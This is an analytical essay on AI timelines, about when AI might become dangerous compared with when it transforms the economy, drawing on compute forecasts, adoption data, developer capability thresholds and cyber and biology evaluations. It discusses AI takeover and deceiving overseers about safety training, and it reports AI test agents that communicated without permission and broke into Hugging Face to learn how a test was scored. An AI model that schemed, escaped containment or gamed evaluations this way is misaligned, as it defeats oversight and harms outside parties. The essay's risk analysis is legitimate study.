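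On Cotra's projections, developers could afford by 2060 to train models ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take massive computation to attempt even once. They would also have had forty years to improve algorithms and remove other obstacles, about as long as the time between the Apple IIe home computer and Karnofsky's post. Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then. He would normally translate that into a 60–65% chance of arrival by 2060, but he lowers it to 50% because he thinks such an unusual claim carries a burden of proof.

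By 2100, developers could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed. That date was also eighty years away when he wrote, which is longer than programmable computers had existed. He puts the probability of transformative AI by 2100 at only two in three because he finds it hard to justify great confidence about anything so far away.

### What the arithmetic supports

Each side is making a claim about how affordable compute relates to TAI, and a simple formula separates the claims. Let P be the probability that the compute for Cotra's route is affordable by some year. Let s be the probability that TAI has arrived by that year if the compute is affordable, and r the probability that it has arrived by another route if the compute is not. Then

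probability of TAI = P × s + (1 − P) × r

Cotra's model gives a P of 46% for 2050. The values of s and r below are invented.

| s | r | Probability of TAI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 46% |
| 100% | 20% | 57% |
| 70% | 0% | 32% |
| 70% | 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 10% | 28% |

The date of affordable compute is the date of TAI only under the first row's assumption that the compute is both sufficient and necessary. There are good reasons to doubt both parts of that assumption. A developer with the compute may lack a method or the data, so s is below 100%. A better algorithm or a collection of narrower systems could achieve TAI with less compute than the anchors require, so r is above zero.

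Cotra's argument about other paths corresponds to the second row, where other routes can only raise the probability. The argument gives an upper bound on the median date only if s is 100%. Her "central estimate" requires the two errors to roughly cancel, as they do in the fourth row. They might, but her model doesn't provide values for s and r.

Yudkowsky is right that a compute forecast can't give a date without those values. But his claim that it tells us almost nothing requires s and r to be nearly equal, so that having the compute hardly changes the chance of TAI. That was a reasonable assumption in 1988, when nobody knew how to use more compute. It is hard to defend after several years in which more effective compute kept producing more capable models.

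The arithmetic therefore fits Karnofsky's reading best, although his bounds depend on his judgement about obstacles as much as on the model. For 2100 the model gives 78% and he gives about 67%. This implies an s of about 86% if no other route could work, but only about 71% if other routes had an even chance of succeeding by then. Some of the gap between the model's figure and his comes from the burden of proof he applies to all such claims.

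Cotra's reading is weaker now that the medians are earlier. She expected her model's probabilities to be too high for the near future and too low for the distant future, with 2050 somewhere between. A date of 2036 leaves less time to collect data or discover another route. Today's much larger investment could speed up both, but there is no particular reason to expect errors that might have cancelled at 2050 to cancel at 2036 as well.

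### More code, but not much more software

A capable AI system can't change the economy until people use it. Software is a good place to look for this delay, since programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared how the output of the two changed.

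The table gives their estimates for developers using all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
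| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers wrote seventeen times as much code and released 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard production function with that elasticity and, for illustration, equal weights is

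Y = [½ X^(−3) + ½ H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

where X is the code coming in, H is the human effort at the next stage, and Y is the finished output. All three start at 1. If X doubles and H stays the same, Y rises by 21%. If X becomes infinite, Y still rises by only 26%. Faster code generation is soon worth almost nothing unless the human stage speeds up too.

Customer uptake may be another limit. The number of new apps grew in three of the four marketplaces studied and changed little in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't grow in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data are consistent with either explanation. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which may account for some of the benefit.

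One company shows how long the change can take even under good conditions. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told several hundred engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year, and gave them AI tools with no spending limits. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI, then kept growing as they gained experience. The firm reached its target in the tenth month.

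The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Within months, automated review covered more changes than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat. The company had partly removed the bottleneck by automating review, which suggests that the human limits in the formula can loosen quite quickly. But He et al. regard the firm as an upper bound on what to expect elsewhere, and even there the gains barely reached the older parts of the code.

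### How far AI has spread among firms

Most of the economy is less prepared than this firm. Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks a sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share answering yes rising from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026. At that pace, about eight percentage points a year, half of all businesses would be using AI by late 2029.

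Earlier figures are much lower, partly because the survey question changed. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any business function", according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Adoption also varies by sector and firm size. In the spring of 2026, about 40% of businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with 14% in retail. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, puts the figure for firms with at least 250 employees at 40.7% in October. Because large firms employ more people, the share of firms using AI understates the share of workers at those firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms accounted for 32% of employment.

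A business can use AI without reorganising around it. In the same study, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. A Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of its small-business programme found much wider use, at 86% (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). These owners are not typical, and only 18% of the AI users among them had fully integrated it into their core operations, while 84% said it had not changed the size of their workforce.

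Companies went through something similar with earlier information technology. Research found that the large computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised their work, taught staff new skills and let more people make decisions.

None of this directly measures how fast a transformative system would spread, because today's tools aren't transformative. A system that could review code, run a release and redesign a company's procedures would remove many of the human steps that now limit output. Firms might also adopt it much faster than they adopt a tool that needs constant supervision.

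Hobbhahn's upper limit of four years depends on the new system doing most of the work of deploying itself. Four years is plenty of time for the training run, and for a well-equipped software firm to change how it works. But at the present rate of adoption, about 42% of American businesses would still not be using AI at all four years from now, and economic growth of 20–30% a year requires far more than businesses simply using AI. If the system doesn't do most of that work, his zero to four years is a better guess for when a transformative model will exist than for when it will have transformed the economy.

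## Why AI could be dangerous before it is transformative

Slow adoption delays AI's transformation of the economy, but a criminal can use a new AI tool long before most firms have reorganised around it. Hobbhahn has a more general reason to expect danger first, which is that causing severe harm takes a less capable system than transforming the economy. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he writes that he wouldn't be very surprised if the AI systems of 2033 could cause more than $100 billion of economic damage. That is three years before his median date for when the compute to train transformative AI becomes affordable.

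The two bars are far apart in dollar terms. Growth of 20% would add about $20 trillion in a year to a world economy of roughly $100 trillion, two hundred times Hobbhahn's figure. The gap doesn't prove his claim, because the cost of a harm is a poor measure of the ability needed to cause it.

His threshold also leaves open whether the $100 billion must come from one event or can be a running total. The Jakarta Post's *Fridge hacks and finance attacks flag AI insecurity* (2026), an opinion column, mentions industry estimates of trillions of dollars in worldwide losses from hacking and sabotage. If those loose estimates are right, AI would pass $100 billion in total by causing a few per cent of the losses. Causing that much damage in a single event would be much harder. Hackers took $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed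 cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026), and about seventeen such thefts would total $100 billion.

Hobbhahn writes in his post that AI could become dangerous 5 to 15 years before TAI, or "somewhere between 2015 and 2035" in his forecasts, but his own medians give different ranges.

| Version of his forecast | Median | 15 years earlier | 5 years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
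| Aggressive | 2032 | 2017 | 2027 |
| Best guess | 2036 | 2021 | 2031 |
| Independent impression | 2041 | 2026 | 2036 |

To get a range of 2015 to 2035, he would have to place TAI between 2030 and 2040, then subtract the longer gap from 2030 and the shorter gap from 2040. The year 2015 was already seven years in the past when he wrote, and it makes sense only for a much milder harm than $100 billion of damage, such as recommendation algorithms that push people towards extreme views.

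The range is also hard to reconcile with his remark that a dangerous system in 2033 wouldn't surprise him. If danger comes at least five years before a 2036 median, it comes by 2031, so he should expect a dangerous system in 2033. The conflict is smaller if he measures the gap from the economic impact, which he puts up to four years after the compute becomes affordable, because 2033 is then three to seven years before the impact. He may also have had different harms in mind. These are rough guesses, and the argument behind them has to be tested on particular harms.

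### What each harm requires

To transform an economy, AI must do many tasks reliably and for less than people charge, but some harms require only one success, at almost any price. Daniel Kokotajlo makes this point in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for office work, but it could direct a political faction from behind the scenes.

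He also imagines a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. To compete with a worker who earns $50 an hour, it would have to become 200 times cheaper. At the measured rates of improvement in chips and algorithms, training costs fall about 4.5-fold a year. If running costs fell as fast, the AI would take about three and a half years to become competitive. Meanwhile, its owner could use it for anything worth $10,000 an hour.

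Of the ways AI could be dangerous, helping malicious users probably requires the least capability, because the person supplies the motive, the money and the physical work, and the AI only has to supply what the person lacks. It may not need much compute either. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It took only 10^20 FLOP to train, about a thousandth of GPT-3's total, and similar tools could help somebody develop a biological weapon. AlphaFold's training compute is more than fourteen orders of magnitude below Cotra's median for the medium-horizon anchor, so we can't use a forecast of compute for TAI to predict when such tools will appear.

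They expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models. Knowledge alone isn't enough to make a weapon. An attacker also needs laboratory equipment and materials, which governments can control, for instance by having companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. An AI could help make such a weapon with much less capability than TAI requires, but we can't infer from this when anyone will succeed with that help.

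An AI system needs more ability to carry out a cyberattack alone than to help a person with one. It has to find a weakness, exploit it and carry out many further steps undetected. But all of this happens on computers, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. An AI agent that succeeded in 1% of its attempts would be useless as an employee, but it would break into a hundred organisations if it tried 10,000. TAI would clearly require more ability than this. The damage also depends on the defenders, who can use AI to find the same weaknesses first.

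Autonomous action outside human control varies widely in difficulty. At the low end, a system pursues a goal nobody gave it, gets around its restrictions, and does damage before people stop it. An AI that set off a recession by trading stocks would be dangerous even if it couldn't do most jobs and was switched off the next day. Staying active for years while people try to shut it down is much harder, because the system must keep finding computers to run on and somebody has to keep those computers working.

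Seizing power is the hardest case to judge. Kokotajlo suggests that the skills for politics or war may be easier to develop than the skills for speeding up the whole economy, since researchers have often been wrong about which abilities would come first. A takeover could also be quicker than economic growth, which requires new products, tests and factories. Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. An AI might not have to govern anyone if it could persuade the authorities that its safety training had worked and that the people asking for more safeguards were paranoid.

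These are possibilities, as Kokotajlo presents them. Anyone attempting a political takeover has to beat opponents who may have similar AI, so they need an advantage over those opponents rather than a fixed level of skill. A takeover by force, with automated armies, could require more capability than TAI does. Hobbhahn's argument is therefore strong for misuse and cyberattacks, but only plausible for takeovers.

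At least one harm would come after AI becomes transformative rather than before. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses how people could lose influence without any attack. Those in power have to look after the population partly because they need its work, and that reason weakens as AI takes over the work. Because this loss of influence comes from AI replacing workers, it can't be complete until much of that replacement has happened.

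### An AI that still needs people

One objection to Hobbhahn is that an AI able to displace humanity must first be able to make chips and robots. If it killed everyone without that ability, its power stations would fail and it would stop running. An AI that could run mines, factories and power stations by itself would already be economically transformative, so on this view the danger could not come before transformative AI.

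In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) later turned the same requirement into a forecasting target by asking when AI systems and their machinery could keep making more copies of themselves if every human suddenly died. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that they would have to repair the power supply and buildings, mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the chips, and eventually find replacements for materials that ran out. She thinks AI systems might reach this point within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

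The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful but disagree about why. Cotra thinks the main problem is their brains, which better AI would fix. Lee thinks their hands are far worse than human hands and that they break down too often to replace people, who can work for thirty years.

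Lee also expects physical products to spread slowly even when they work. Six years earlier, he visited a company that made sidewalk delivery robots and thought the robots would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Once a humanoid robot has all the necessary abilities, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million to a billion cheap, easily repaired ones.

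Cotra asks whether doubling robot production every year would change Lee's mind. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, this would produce about 10 million in total after ten years and 100 million after a little over thirteen. Her ten-year date therefore requires faster growth, a smaller robot workforce than Lee's, or another route. She allows for one in which very intelligent systems direct laboratory work and develop tiny self-replicating machines.

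They also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of specialists know how particular machines behave. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because chip production is so profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Neither has much direct evidence. Lee's examples show how long deployment has taken with people doing the engineering, which is what Cotra expects to change.

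The objection holds for an AI that wants to survive human extinction, a danger that is decades away on Lee's timeline, but not for takeover in general. Cotra points out that AIs could control the world while depending on people for essential physical work, or become self-sufficient with help from people they had deceived or coerced. Kokotajlo adds that some AIs might not care about surviving a catastrophe, and that people could cause one with AI by accident or on purpose.

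This makes the number of people an AI population needs more informative than the date when it needs none. Cotra guesses that it would need tens of millions today. She imagines AI systems directing a few thousand unskilled workers through earpieces and head-mounted cameras, while robots do everything else. Once the number is that small, a few coerced people or willing helpers could be enough. Lee accepts that an AI could direct human workers this way a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he thinks the AI would need far more people, because somebody has to be on site to work on a cable in a crawl space or at a mine in Chile.

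In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three levels of automation by asking what would happen to an industry if its people left. At "adequacy" the machines could still produce something. At "parity" the industry would lose more by giving up its AI than its people, and at "supremacy" output would rise if the people left. She thinks that once AI reaches supremacy over everything that goes into producing AI, including chips and power, militaries will be fully automated and a takeover would be trivial. That level is well past self-sufficiency, and a takeover could become possible much earlier. She also warns that changing the definition can double or triple the median of a forecast that is only a few years out.

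### A point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo argues for forecasting the "point of no return" rather than the date of a takeover. He defines this as the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so, which can come years before an AI controls anything.

In one of his examples, a developer has trained a superhuman AI and kept it contained, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals. Other developers are about to build their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. In another, weaker systems are already making so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing development. His third example requires only AI that is good at persuasion, which could make public debate so partisan that governments and AI companies no longer take warnings seriously.

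All three could happen before growth reaches anything like 20% a year, although in the second the economy is already changing. Kokotajlo argues more generally that the abilities that lead to a point of no return may differ from those that speed up growth, and that the two sets take different lengths of time to have an effect. Anyone who expects the point of no return to coincide with faster growth therefore has to show why. Either could come first if the important abilities arrive separately, and if they arrive together, AI may advance so fast that it becomes dangerous before new products reach the market.

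Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent, though he warns against relying on it. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth only picked up strongly around 1850. Many of the peoples they conquered had passed the point of no return before growth accelerated. The precedent shows that a shift in power can precede a growth boom. It doesn't show that one technology will cause both in that order, since the conquerors relied on ships and guns, and the later growth relied heavily on steam.

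His conclusion is more modest than the examples suggest. He thinks the point of no return is reasonably likely to come before growth accelerates, but accepts that it could come at the same time or years later. He also allows that people may lose influence gradually, in a process that perhaps began years ago. A single date would then be an approximation, and nobody could check a forecast of it until long afterwards, if at all.

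### From the first developer to everyone else

A danger date also depends on who has the ability. Pilz and colleagues, in a longer 2023 version of their paper, write the performance p that a developer gets for an investment of i dollars as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h is the number of operations the money buys and f_a is the performance that algorithms get out of those operations. As chips and algorithms improve, the same performance costs less, which they call the access effect. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify images with 93% accuracy, and in 2021 it cost $5. The same investment also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. The richest developers therefore reach a new ability first and are usually some way beyond it when others catch up.

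Suppose a model with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion to train. If training costs keep falling 4.5-fold a year, a company with $10 million could train an equivalent model after about three years, and a small group with $100,000 could do so after about six. A loss of control could happen in the first year, because it takes only one developer. Widespread misuse would come later, when people whom no large company would knowingly supply can afford to train such a model themselves.

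That delay can also disappear. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, or thieves leak them, anyone with enough hardware can run the model immediately. Without thorough testing, the developer may not know about a dangerous ability until outsiders find it. However, the leading companies keep some of their best methods secret, which slows everyone else down.

The interval gives defenders time, because the leading developers can use their better models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. In August 2026, more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that there was only a "limited window" to do this for cyberattacks (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, 2026). Attacks rose sharply that October, and experts quoted by The Business Times attributed much of the increase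 in hackers' effectiveness to freely available AI agents. Defence may be harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a poison designed with a worse one.

### Why the gap can't be subtracted from the median

Even if Hobbhahn knew the typical gap between each danger and TAI, he couldn't find the danger's median date by subtracting that gap from 2036. Suppose AI becomes dangerous after one stage and transformative after a second, and each stage independently lasts 1 year with probability 0.6 or 10 years with probability 0.4. The median time to TAI is then 11 years and the median gap is 1 year, so subtracting would put the danger at 10 years, but its median is actually 1 year.

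| Years until dangerous | Further years until transformative | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.16 |

Each stage has a median of 1 year, but the probability that both are over after 2 years is only 36%. It passes 50% at 11 years, which is therefore the median for transformative AI.

A forecaster who knew only that median and the median gap of 1 year would subtract the gap and expect danger in 10 years. The true median time until danger is 1 year, so anyone who planned safeguards around the 10-year estimate would probably have them ready nine years late.

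Averages don't have this problem, since each stage lasts 4.6 years on average and both together last 9.2. Subtracting medians can also work if the stages' lengths depend on each other. If both stages were always quick or both always slow, the total would be 2 years with probability 0.6 and 20 years with probability 0.4, and subtraction would give the right answer. So the forecaster has to know how the gap varies with the date, which none of Hobbhahn's figures show.

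If AI becomes dangerous before it is transformative because danger requires less effective compute, the gap between the two is a fixed amount of compute, and its length in years depends on how fast effective compute grows. With Hobbhahn's rates for chips and algorithms and Cotra's early rate for spending, effective compute grows about 2.9-fold a year. At that rate, a gap of 3 years corresponds to 1.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and a gap of 5 to 15 years to 2.3 to 7 orders of magnitude. At the measured rate of 10.7-fold a year, developers would cross the same gaps in about 1.4 years and 2.3 to 6.8 years. Faster progress therefore brings both dates forward and shortens the time between them.

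The conversion is rough and doesn't apply to tools like AlphaFold that need little compute, but it helps in judging the long end of Hobbhahn's range. In his takeoff model, Davidson put six orders of magnitude between an AI that can do 1% of the world's work and one that can do all of it. A gap of seven orders would mean that an AI becomes dangerous when it can do less than 1% of that work, which is believable for fraud but much harder to believe for seizing power.

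## What capability tests and incidents show about danger so far

Hobbhahn argued in 2022 that AI would become dangerous before it became transformative, but he had little evidence at the time. Since then, developers and governments have tested AI systems for dangerous abilities, and some systems have caused damage.

This evidence comes in three forms that are easy to confuse. A model can show an ability in a test, often under easier conditions than it would meet in the real world. A developer can declare that a model has reached a capability threshold, a predefined level of dangerous ability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. And an AI, or someone using one, can do harm. Developers sometimes declare a threshold reached as a precaution, before tests have settled the question, and a model below every threshold can still do harm.

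### How a developer declares a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels in each of three areas. A model at "High" significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at "Critical" creates a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

| Area | High | Critical |
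|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making known weapons, compared with the tools of 2021 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
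| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The economic figure is somewhat above Hobbhahn's $100 billion, so OpenAI's thresholds concern damage at least as large as he had in mind.

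OpenAI first runs automated tests on each model, having decided beforehand which scores would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. Experts can then probe the model by hand or run laboratory studies. The testers use a version that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available, because a determined attacker would try to do the same. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since people keep finding better ways to use a finished model. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

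The committee makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment", with no single score deciding the outcome. OpenAI therefore makes a declaration under uncertainty, and it also wants to sell the model.

OpenAI's ratings also leave out some of the dangers from the previous section. The company tracks only harms that would be measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. It dropped persuasion for not meeting these criteria. It has no High or Critical level for an AI's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, because it did not think it understood that threat well enough. Unless OpenAI changes its categories, models could gain these abilities without OpenAI declaring it.

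### OpenAI's ratings from July 2025 to September 2026

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But earlier models had been close to the threshold, and the company reasoned that a series of small improvements could push a model past it without any single improvement looking alarming.

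The model did better than its predecessors on questions about laboratory procedures that had gone wrong, but worse than the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. It scored above the 80th percentile of PhD-level experts on questions about practical knowledge that outsiders rarely have. Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with it and saw large benefits for people who already had laboratory experience. They also found that it made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

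OpenAI rated the same model below High in cybersecurity. In a simulated attack on a small online retailer, none of the models it tested succeeded alone, or even with a rough plan to follow.

The cyber rating changed seven months later. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, to be very capable in cybersecurity but still below High. Its successor was the first launch the company treated as High, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February. This was again a precaution, as the company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026). Altman left out this uncertainty when he wrote that it was the first model that "hits" High.

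On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September, it believed that the model had met the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Because some of those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks.

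This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had for either High rating, because the testers watched the model do a good part of what the definition describes. Applying the definition still takes some judgement, because it requires "many" critical systems and the expert assessments that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system.

OpenAI released Astra two days later and announced it in its *Safety overview* (2026). The company had planned to limit the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. In OpenAI's own tests, which tried to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve got past Astra's refusals, and OpenAI relies on separate monitoring to catch those.

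### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with making known chemical or biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers help with developing new ones. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers.

Anthropic had been cautious about known weapons for over a year. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 reports that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached an earlier version of the weapons threshold, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

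The danger from new weapons is harder to judge. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still judged that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but considered this much less clear than for its earlier models.

The wording of CB-2 had recently changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to describe a model that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. A model must now be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to meet, and Mythos 5, as Anthropic described it, might have met the old one. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, list updated thresholds for new weapons and for automating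 AI research.

Anthropic later concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 either. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed this decision, noted that it relied heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May.

A developer can change when it declares a threshold crossed by rewording the threshold. Similarly, in 2022 Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI moved to an earlier date partly because she lowered her bar for what counts as transformative.

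### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, provides a check on the developers' own ratings. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network. The AI starts with a foothold in the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, with progress scored by milestone. AISI estimates the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

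In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving near that limit, so more tokens would probably have raised its score.

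A month later, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the same model had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three successes for the earlier version. The newer version also finished a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. With so few attempts, the increase on The Last Ones could be chance, though the Cooling Tower result suggests a real improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

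An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt were independent and succeeded 30% of the time, the chance of at least one success in five would be

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%.

This assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker, which was true in AISI's simulation. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. On a real network, the first failure might alert the defenders and spoil the next four attempts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

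AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. The newest figures are very uncertain because the test includes only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

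### 153 novices in a biology laboratory

The best experiment on whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology found a much smaller effect than the written tests suggest. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet without AI, while the other could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with their safety classifiers switched off.

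The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
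| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the main measure was far from statistically significant. But with only nine successes in total, the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval includes effects ranging from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to a success rate 2.6 times as high. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

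The trial does count against a very large effect. Only four people in the AI group succeeded, whereas the trial's designers had expected about 40% of the group (31 people) to succeed and outside forecasters had expected 27% (about 21 people).

There were signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI got further on average, and more of them than of the people without AI reached each intermediate step, for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers fitted a model that combined all the tasks, and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

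A biological attack could need only one person to succeed. OpenAI's experts had thought the real danger was a resourceful, persistent novice, and we can learn little about such people from average completion rates. However, Hong and colleagues made the work easier than it would be outside the trial by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the tasks, and not asking anyone to combine them into one project.

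The participants' experience also suggests why high test scores did not carry over. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching. The models also often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* summarises a later analysis by SecureBio and RAND, which found that the models often gave participants incorrect advice. Better models could fix that problem without improving anyone's manual skills, so a repeat of the trial with 2026 models might have a different result.

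Future systems may also take over some of the practical work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test from November in which OpenAI's newer model had to carry out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. The test is closer to OpenAI's definition of Critical than to its definition of High, because it measures what the model can do without a person.

Specialised models are a separate concern. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models trained on genomes to design 16 working viruses that infect and kill bacteria. Trained scientists did the laboratory work, so the result is little evidence of what novices could do, but it shows that relatively small models can help design something biologically new.

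### Harm outside the tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were supposed to be isolated while they worked on a test of cyber ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and files without permission, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. As far as METR could tell, the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

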